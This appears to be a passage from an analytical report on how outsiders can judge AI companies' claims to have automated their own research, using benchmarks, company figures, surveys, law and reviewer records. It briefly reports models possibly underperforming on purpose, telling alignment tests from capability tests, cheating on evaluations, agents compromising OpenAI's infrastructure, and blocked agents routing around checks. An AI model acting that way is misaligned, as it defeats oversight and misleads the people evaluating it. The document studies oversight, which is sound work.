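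Contamination can raise a score too, as it did when Opus 4.7 reused a later speedrun record from its training data. Shadow evaluations are appealing in large part because they prevent this by using unpublished questions, but each question can be used only until its answer goes online.

### Scores that are too low

Evaluators can also underestimate an agent by giving it poor tools. METR let its NanoGPT agents use four machines with H100 chips continuously, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its agents would have achieved the same speed-ups for much less money with a better harness, but probably not larger ones. In Prime Intellect's August study, the choice of harness also affected how far Kimi K3 got.

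Short time limits have a larger effect on scores. In the same study, a one-day limit would have halved Fable 5's score. A test with a budget of a few hundred dollars is also weak evidence of what AI can do at a company that can spend millions.

A model might also do badly on purpose, for example because it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. METR looked for this when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concludes that the model was unlikely to have underperformed on purpose. The same review caught many cases of cheating.

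That check may be harder to repeat. In November 2026 METR researchers compared 19 tests of alignment, which examine whether a model behaves as intended, with 36 tests of capability. METR reports that recent models can increasingly distinguish the two kinds, often because something in the test environment looks fake. A model that can do this could behave differently on each kind of test, though the finding does not show that any model underperforms.

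A company's staff have little incentive to spend another month improving the harness if a high score would trigger the company's pledge to pause or add safeguards. An outsider should therefore ask who ran the test, how much they spent on it and what would have happened if the model had passed.

### What a failure or a success would prove

Whether a failed test refutes the claim depends on which kind of full automation the company has announced. If the company says only that no person took part in the research, a failed test is little evidence against the claim, because agents with poor judgment could run a laboratory without people for six months and achieve very little.

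A failure is much more damaging to the claim that people are dispensable, but only if the evaluators tested something close to what the company uses and the research requires the missing skill. The published tests leave both points in doubt. They mostly use public models in general-purpose harnesses, whereas a company can use its newest internal model in a harness designed around its own code. The company may also have found a way to make progress with less judgment. Still, the shadow evaluations, AutoResearchEval and METR's evaluation-design task all found weak judgment, in different models and with different graders. By late 2026, these results are enough reason for an outsider to ask a company exactly how its agents get around the problem.

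Passing a test in which somebody else supplies the research questions would not show that agents can do all of AI research, because choosing the questions is part of the research. Suppose a company gives its agents 20 unpublished research questions, and independent experts, who do not know which papers are by people, accept all 20 of the agents' papers. If the questions are a fair sample, we can be 95% confident that the agents succeed at least 86% of the time (0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86). This would be impressive evidence that agents can carry out a project once somebody has chosen it, and far stronger than anything published so far.

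The company could let the agents choose the questions too, and give them a fixed computing budget for a full cycle of research. If the agents then made progress about as fast as the company's own teams, it would be hard to argue that AI still lacked the ability to do the research. But the scores would not show whether the company still used its researchers to choose and correct every project.

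## What laboratories report about themselves

AI companies themselves provide nearly all the public evidence about how much of their research is automated. OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed figures in 2026. Neither claimed full automation, but a company that did would probably support its claim with similar figures.

### How much OpenAI's agents work

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its intern goal and described how its research staff use agents. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, the agents' total running time was shorter than the staff's working time.

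The 3.1 figure is equivalent to less than one nonstop agent per person, rather than three extra researchers, because an agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, or 4.2 agent-workdays for each day of a 40-hour human week. An hour also counts the same whether the agent fixes a serious bug or makes no progress. The figure could also understate what agents contribute, since an agent may do in an hour what takes a person a day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly concludes that 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents and doesn't show how many researchers they could replace.

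In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day, and one in ten used more than $7,000 worth. By October the median was $2,400, and running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These amounts are based on the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI's own costs may be much lower, so outsiders cannot use the figures to compare the cost of agents with that of staff. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

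OpenAI then sorted the agents' output, measured in tokens, into Epoch AI's six phases of research. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring of training runs have grown notably since. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

That last result is only weak evidence that people still do the planning, because it is based on token counts. An agent may write 100,000 tokens of code to carry out a decision that takes 20 tokens to state. Even if agents made every important decision at OpenAI, planning might still be a tiny share of their output.

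The actions of people at OpenAI are better evidence. The company says its people still set the priorities and decide which results to follow up and whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They used that authority in July, after OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it uses for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Human approval there is therefore more than a formality, at least when something has gone visibly wrong.

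Researchers at OpenAI seem to rely less on colleagues for technical support. They now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for help, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel run by people. Several teams had held office hours for researchers whose experiments were failing, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This evidence is small but persuasive, because nobody set up the channel to measure automation and staff had no reason to make the numbers look good.

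### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI also estimated how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. An AI classifier used the session records to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to judge whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 40 out of 100 such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 20 without help.

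The November follow-up counted only tasks that agents completed unaided. OpenAI reported that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

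The curve from the previous section converts these figures into a time horizon. If typical tasks in the two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, agents at OpenAI complete half of the tasks that take a person 2.2 hours, and 80% of those that take 16 minutes. Two points are not enough to fit a curve reliably, but the 16 minutes matches Naam's figure for OpenAI. Even 2.2 hours is far short of the working week that the best models reach on METR's new tests.

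The rise from 23% to 46% is harder to interpret, because researchers changed what they delegated. Suppose there were only two kinds of task, with constant success rates of 79% and 25%. If the easier kind made up 10% of the work in March and 40% in October, the overall rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. If researchers instead gave the agents harder work as they came to trust them, the rise would understate the improvement. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the rate for a fixed mix of tasks.

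The classifier is another source of error. Random mistakes would make progress look smaller. If the classifier were wrong one time in ten in each direction, a true rate of 23% would appear as 28%, and a true rate of 46% as 47%. Systematic mistakes are more worrying, because an AI judge may accept a confident report of success that a researcher would reject, and may do so more often as agents write more convincing reports.

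In the September charts, OpenAI also left out every session whose outcome was unclear. If 40 sessions out of 100 succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear, the published success rate is 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Unclear outcomes are probably most common in open-ended research, where agents did worst in the tests described in the previous section.

The most important omission from the figures is a human baseline. Researchers also fail at many of the things they try, so without their success rate on the same tasks, nobody can tell whether 46% is poor or close to human performance. Even a 100% success rate would not establish full automation, because people chose which tasks to delegate.

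OpenAI's staff gave mixed reports about AI agents in November. Those interviewed criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this answer implies that six people with agents produce about as much as ten without, so agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. However, the trade was hypothetical, and some teams might lose little output by giving up their least productive members.

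### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged (added to the shared codebase) eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. That number had stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code that nobody merged.

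Anthropic warned that eight is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity over quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, asked how large the gain would have to be anyway. Kwa (2026) estimates uplift, the gain in output that people get from using AI compared with working without it, and starts from a standard formula in economics:

research output = (code output)^*β* × (other output)^(1 − *β*)

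Here *β* is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If AI multiplies code output by eight and changes nothing else, it multiplies research output by 8^*β*. Kwa assumes coding took half the time, which gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

The uplift depends heavily on the assumed share of time spent coding. If that share were a third, the uplift would be exactly 2, and if it were a fifth, about 1.5. Kwa is quite unsure of the true share and chose one half because it is roughly the median of what the people he asked considered reasonable.

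The formula also assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, but Kwa found that changing this assumption barely changes the answer. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, researchers would shift their time from coding to thinking, and could produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. That would free so much time for other work that the uplift would still be 2.75. If code can instead replace most other work, researchers would code almost all day. AI would then need to make each hour only 4.2 times as productive to explain the same increase, and the uplift would be 3.07. The two effects nearly cancel when code output grows by a factor of about 7.4, which happens to be close to eight.

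AI may also help less with important code than with trivial code. When Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. His central estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Kwa discusses three ways in which the uplift could be below 2 after all:

- **Longer code.** AI may use more lines to do the same job. Data from METR's randomized trial of early 2025 suggest a factor of 1.83, though with wide uncertainty. Eight times as much code would then be worth about 4.4 times as much, and the uplift would be between 1.84 and 2.08.
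- **Code of little value.** Staff at METR have used AI to build such things as a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks, which they would never have written by hand.
- **Coding for its own sake.** Kwa's model assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research. They may spend longer on coding because it has become more fun.

Longer code probably does not explain the whole increase. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and it rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and eight times in the quarter after that. The other two explanations are harder to dismiss, because both become more likely when code takes little effort to produce.

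Even a large uplift would not show that Anthropic no longer needed its researchers. In Kwa's formula, research output would be zero if nobody did the other half of the work, no matter how much code was written.

### What Anthropic's staff and safety documents report

Anthropic also asks its staff about AI's effect on their work and publishes the answers in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. For the Claude Opus 4.6 card of February 2026, 16 people estimated how much the model had raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5 times normal output. Because the sample is so small, removing the highest answer would lower the mean to about 115%.

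In March, 130 people took part in a poll about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower but found large gains plausible. Yet according to the model's system card, as quoted by Kwa, the effect on the overall pace of progress was "well short" of a doubling, and the acceleration was more in engineering than in research judgment.

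The two estimates can both be right, because progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that progress speeds up by the gain in labor raised to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. By the same formula, a true uplift of four would more than double it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* therefore asks what the poll measured. Read literally, a fourfold uplift means that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could fit four hours of work into every hour. It is doubtful that the 130 respondents had that in mind.

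Anthropic uses such evidence in its risk reports to argue that its models are safe. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research and criticized the staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, so an outsider with only the report would have had less to go on.

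In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that Anthropic showed METR, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close to a factor of two Anthropic thought the speedup was.

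The estimates for this one company are far apart, mostly because they measure different things.

| Published or measured in 2026 | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| February | 2.5 times | Mean of 16 employees' estimates of their productivity |
| March | 4 times | Median of 130 employees' estimates of their output |
| April | Well short of 2 times | Overall pace of progress, in a system card |
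| April to June | 8 times | Lines of code merged per engineer per day |
| July | About 2.5 times | Kwa's estimate of output per researcher, from code alone |
| August | Just below 2 times | Central estimate of the research speed-up in the private risk report |
| September | At least 1.5 times | Research speed-up in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Someone could accurately quote the eight to argue that automation had nearly arrived, or the 1.5 to play it down.

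In September Anthropic published a more direct measure of full automation, which uses Epoch AI's scale to rate how much of the company's own research AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. In August, 26% of the work was at level 4, where AI leads and a person supervises, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at level 5, where AI needs no person.

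The zero is the most useful number in the index because, if Anthropic announced full automation next year, readers could ask which categories had moved to level 5 and when. The 26% is easier to misread. People still supervised that work, and the figure could have reached 100% with every researcher still needed. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. The second step is much less certain than the first, because a trend in supervised work does not show how soon people could stop supervising it.

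The sampling may also favor AI. The index includes tasks that left a trace in documents or messages, so it may miss an idea that someone had on a walk. It also weights tasks by human working time, so a decision that takes a manager ten minutes counts for little even if it determines what fifty people do for a month. Since Claude rates the work of other copies of Claude, Anthropic should have people rate a sample of the same tasks and publish how often their ratings agree with Claude's.

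Anthropic has also tested its models' research judgment. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. In 64% of cases, another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But Anthropic had picked moments when researchers chose badly. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The first result alone therefore doesn't show that Claude has better research judgment than people.

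### Why honest estimates go wrong

Staff may answer these surveys sincerely and still be wrong, because they have to estimate how much they would have achieved without AI, and people are bad at this. In METR's randomized trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days works many times faster, but the value of the work barely changes if the project hardly needed a dashboard. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about value, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times.

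Those three questions were partly a check on each other. One asked how many months the respondent would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked what fraction of the value they would have delivered. The answers should have been roughly reciprocal, since someone who needed two months instead of one would have delivered half the value in one month. Instead, they were noticeably inconsistent. When one person's answers to nearly the same question disagree, a company should not treat a median of 2 as precise enough to show whether a threshold at 2 has been crossed.

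METR had other reasons to doubt the reported gains. Its own employees, who know about its earlier findings, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR suspects that their estimates were more accurate, though they may have overcorrected or done different work. It also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others, and thought that a fifth had agents doing an impressive amount of work, though probably not ten times as valuable.

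The sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. Very few respondents can have worked as closely with unreleased models as the staff of a leading AI company, so the survey is better evidence about how people misjudge uplift than about the uplift at Anthropic or OpenAI.

METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, survey enough people, and prioritize managers or productivity researchers over individual contributors. Managers can compare what whole teams deliver, but they may have promised their superiors that the tools would be worthwhile.

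Honest staff could also underestimate automation. A researcher who spends the day choosing among an agent's suggestions may feel indispensable and never discover that the agent would have made the same choices. None of these surveys would reveal this mistake, because they ask how much AI adds to a person's work. To find out whether researchers are still needed, a company would have to ask how much they add to the AI's work, and people might find that even harder to answer accurately.

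### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play it down

A company that appears close to automating research looks like a better investment, attracts researchers who want to be there when it happens, and may discourage rivals. It may also have a deadline to meet. OpenAI announced in the month of its deadline that it had built a research intern. The announcement may be true, but OpenAI alone decided what counted as a research intern.

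Lying to investors is risky, as Presto learned, and a company rarely needs to lie when it can choose which true figures to report. Anthropic published one such figure, eight times as much code, with a clear warning, but others can repeat the number without the warning.

The pressure to understate is newer. Anthropic's policy has a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress, so an estimate of 2.1 has consequences for the company that an estimate of 1.9 does not. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra read METR's findings and Anthropic's policy and concluded that it looked as if Anthropic had crossed the line for dramatic acceleration.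 A company can understate its progress without being dishonest, because when the evidence is this uncertain it can choose the interpretation that keeps it below the line and sincerely believe it.

Public alarm and proposals to ban self-improving AI add to the pressure on companies to understate how much of their research is automated. A company that expected such a ban would have a reason to keep calling its agents assistants, and to keep people in the approval process as evidence of human involvement.

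Secrecy is a third possibility. Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access for a separate assessment of how much AI was accelerating its research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, since a list of the research tasks that agents do best would be useful to a competitor. But it means that companies may be least willing to publish the strongest evidence for or against a claim of full automation.

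Some companies want several of these things at once, so an outsider who tries to guess a company's single motive will often be wrong. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the weekend when OpenAI celebrated its intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules.

Statements that go against the speaker's apparent interest at the time are more credible than those that serve it. OpenAI's complaints about "AI slop" and its 25% success rate on inference code are more credible because they appear in a report about how fast its research is accelerating. In a safety report, where a company has an apparent interest in showing that its models remain below a risk threshold, an admission that the threshold may have been crossed would be credible. Comparing what a company tells different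 audiences also helps. If its share prospectus describes research that runs itself and its risk report describes tools that assist researchers, at least one of those descriptions needs explaining.

### What the law requires

No major law yet requires a company to disclose how much of its research it has automated. The rules METR summarized for laboratory staff in January 2026 include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They mostly concern dangerous capabilities and serious accidents.

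California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and to notify the state of critical safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Automated research could come up in those summaries, but the law defines catastrophic risk by its outcome, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It also exempts the summaries from public records requests, so a company could automate all its research without having to tell the public.

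The law may still have an indirect effect. It requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, and it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks both contain thresholds for automated research, so a company that knew it had crossed one and denied it could face a penalty. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a statement such as "not yet by a factor of 2" would almost certainly qualify.

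New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Research that runs smoothly without people is not a safety incident, so companies would not have to report it under this rule.

The European code comes closest to the subject, because it lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they assess a model's risks. The code is voluntary, though companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send their full assessments to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most. The code also concerns what a model could do, so a company could accurately report that its model can automate research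 without saying whether it has put the model in charge of that research.

Several organizations want laboratories to report more. OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies should be required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, and that it would keep publishing figures even without a law. Toner and colleagues argue for giving people outside the companies better evidence of how far automation has gone. IFP's plan for a government threshold would depend on some form of mandatory reporting, since the government can't respond unless it knows the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes standard measures, including the share of research that AI does. The company plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations check these measures from inside the company.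 Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

If a disclosure law let each company choose its own measures, it would produce more figures like those of 2026, which were accurate but hard to compare. At a minimum, the law would have to set one definition of a task, require the same mix of tasks in every report, and make companies count help from contractors as well as employees. It should also require companies to give the public the same central estimate they give regulators, even if they keep the evidence confidential.

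## Company records that show whether people still matter

A laboratory keeps many records that it never publishes, including how many researchers it employs, how much it spends on salaries and on computing, and which jobs ran on its computing clusters and who started them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics of research automation, some based on tests and surveys and others on records like these. The table covers the six that bear most directly on whether people still contribute.

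| Record | Calculation | Reading expected under full automation | Innocent explanation for the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | Share of working hours spent on each activity, from software that classifies what is on the screen | Almost no hours on research itself, with any that remain going to directing and reviewing AI | Priorities changed, or researchers think away from the screen |
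| Headcount | Number of researchers by team and seniority | Falls, or stays level while the staff do other work | Budget cuts, a hiring freeze or a new strategy |
| Distribution of compute | Share of all computing operations used for each purpose | The company's own agents use a growing share | Customers left, or the agents became more wasteful |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Approaches 100% | Larger training runs or more expensive chips |
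| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Share of decisions in which people adopted an AI recommendation without significant changes | Close to 100% | The choices were obvious, or the AI proposed what managers already favored |
| Permission list | Actions that AI may take without human approval | Includes starting large training runs and releasing models | The AI has permission but rarely uses it |

Capital share is the easiest of these to calculate, but also the easiest to misread. If a company's only spending is $9 billion a year on computing for research and $1 billion on researchers, its capital share is 90%. The share rises to 94.7% if the company dismisses half its researchers because agents can do their work, but also if it keeps everyone and doubles its computing. If the price of computing halves and the company buys the same amount, the share falls to 82%, however much work the agents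 have taken over.

The distribution of compute helps tell these cases apart. If all the additional compute went into one enormous training run, the agents' share would fall. A rising share is better evidence of automation, especially if the agents' use grows faster than customers' use, since a company that was merely growing would need more of both. A rising share still doesn't show what the agents are doing, but sorting their work by research phase, as OpenAI did, helps show this. Epoch AI suggests more specific categories, such as "deciding what experiment to run next".

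Headcount may be misleading evidence, although outsiders can estimate it from sites such as LinkedIn. Chan and colleagues expect human labor to become more valuable just before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive while some of the work still needs people. A company could therefore employ more researchers than ever a few months before it needed none. The count should also include contractors.

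For high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run or dividing compute among teams, staff would record in a short survey at the time of each decision whether AI generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

Permission lists are more objective, but practice can differ greatly from the written rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 62% of customers using its programming agent had at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Anthropic's own staff now use a mode in which an automated check approves or blocks each action by default. An examiner should compare the list with logs of what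 ran, and those logs should show whether a person or a program gave each approval.

### Why combinations are stronger

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has fully automated its research, and then sees a reading that is twice as likely if it has as if it hasn't. The chance rises to 18%. Three independent readings of this strength would raise it to 47%. But if two of the three are a higher capital share and more compute for agents, both may reflect the same large purchase of chips. Those two would then count as one reading, and the three together would raise the chance to only 31%.

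It is more useful to combine records that would look different under full automation than under the innocent explanation. Falling headcount may mean that the company is cutting costs. In that case, it should also be canceling projects, and the remaining researchers should be doing much the same work as before. If agents had replaced the people who left, the agents would probably be using more compute, and the company would be running about as many experiments as before.

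A steady headcount does not settle whether the company still needs its researchers. Time records can show whether they have moved from running experiments to overseeing agents, but not whether their oversight is useful. The company still needs overseers who regularly find serious mistakes. If they approve everything and miss obvious errors, it may be keeping them for appearances or to have someone accountable.

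Chan and colleagues note that companies would collect most of these figures themselves. Even accurate figures help only if they are complete, and an auditor would have to check that.

### Illustration: two reviewers and 900 changes a day

A nominal approval is a human sign-off that has no real effect on what happens. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, points out that a record containing only "accept" or "reject" does not show whether the reviewer checked the work carefully or rubber-stamped it. Companies could easily record the time spent on each decision as well.

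Imagine that agents make 900 changes a day to a company's research code, and two reviewers, who work eight hours each, must approve them all:

2 × 8 × 3,600 seconds / 900 changes = 64 seconds per change

That assumes no breaks or meetings. In 64 seconds a reviewer can see roughly what a change is for, but can hardly work out whether it will spoil an experiment. But the average alone doesn't prove that the approvals are nominal. If the reviewers spend five seconds on each of 855 routine changes, they have almost 20 minutes for each of the other 45. An examiner therefore needs the time spent reviewing each change and some indication of how important the change was.

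ProPublica reported that, according to company documents, doctors at the health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. The Cigna Group responded that the process covers common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, and that software matches the codes on a claim with published coverage rules. If the software does the matching, a doctor who signs after 1.2 seconds has probably added little, though this may be a sensible way to handle simple claims.

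A former medical director alleged that Cigna had a dashboard showing how long doctors took to review claims, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Cigna denied using the dashboard's scores to track individual doctors, and denied that an algorithm rejected claims without review. If the dashboard existed as alleged, Cigna routinely recorded review times, and an AI company could do the same just as easily.

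Recorded review times have to measure people's attention, however. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. The code had probably just waited longer in a queue, since the approval rate rose from 30% to 37% and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. A company could still present the longer times as growing care.

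Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely reason for the extra approvals. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, the researchers did not measure code quality directly. If the agents had improved, reviewers were right to approve more of their work and comment less.

Active working time is more informative. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes introduced a bug that the supplied checks did not reveal. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the bug and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though they may have spent some of the extra time fixing it. At 10.8 minutes per change, the two reviewers in the illustration could handle about 89 changes a day.

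Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on tasks where they caught the bug (62%) than on tasks where they missed it (42.5%). Software that tracks researchers' time could easily record careful reading as idle time.

### What happens after a rejection

Reviewers who never reject anything may be inattentive, or the agents may be doing good work. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. Yet users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. They seem to care more about the direction of the work than about single steps, so counting only the permission prompts would badly underestimate their influence.

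To interpret a rejection rate, an examiner needs to know how many mistakes there were to find. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking defects in random samples of AI-produced code, data analyses and logs of training runs, and recording how people reviewed each item and when each defect was found. If reviewers stopped 10 serious defects in a month and another 90 were found later, the reviewers caught at most 10%. If approved work has as many defects as similar unreviewed work, the review adds little.

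A rejection also has to change the outcome to count as human influence. Suppose the two reviewers reject 27 of the 900 changes, or 3%, but the agents resubmit 25 of them with a better description and no other change, and the reviewers approve them. The reviewers have then stopped only 2 of the 900 changes, or about 0.2%. An agent may also reach the same result another way. When an automated check blocks an action in Claude Code, for example, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. That may be what the user wants, but an examiner should follow a sample of rejections for a few weeks before counting them.

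An objection in the records may have come from an AI reviewer rather than a person. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. After Anthropic introduced AI reviewers, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person still gives the final approval, but someone who passes on an AI reviewer's objection contributes much less than someone who finds the problem, so the records should show whether a person or an AI found it.

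### Planting errors to see who notices

The most direct way to test reviewers is to give them something they should reject. For a study of its permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

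The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, so people may do better at work. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace human approval with the automated check. But Dissanayake and colleagues, who had no such product to promote, also found that people missed most of the hidden bugs, resolving only 28 of 71. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a company could not identify its weak reviewers by asking how sure they were. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the bugs and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

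In medicine, too, wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

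Training people to evaluate AI output critically may not stop them from being misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's advice. Deliberate errors in that advice for half the cases lowered their diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points. So an AI company expert's agreement with an agent is weak evidence that the expert reached the same conclusion independently.

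Airports have used planted errors for years. A system called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns or explosives into X-ray images of real baggage and records whether the screener notices. AI companies could similarly plant faulty code or a misleading analysis, as long as they removed it before it did any damage.

*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results and using a large, representative set of threats before judging one screener. The same caution would apply to reviewers tested with planted errors. A reviewer who catches 7 of 10 might have a true catch rate anywhere between 35% and 93%, at 95% confidence. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%.

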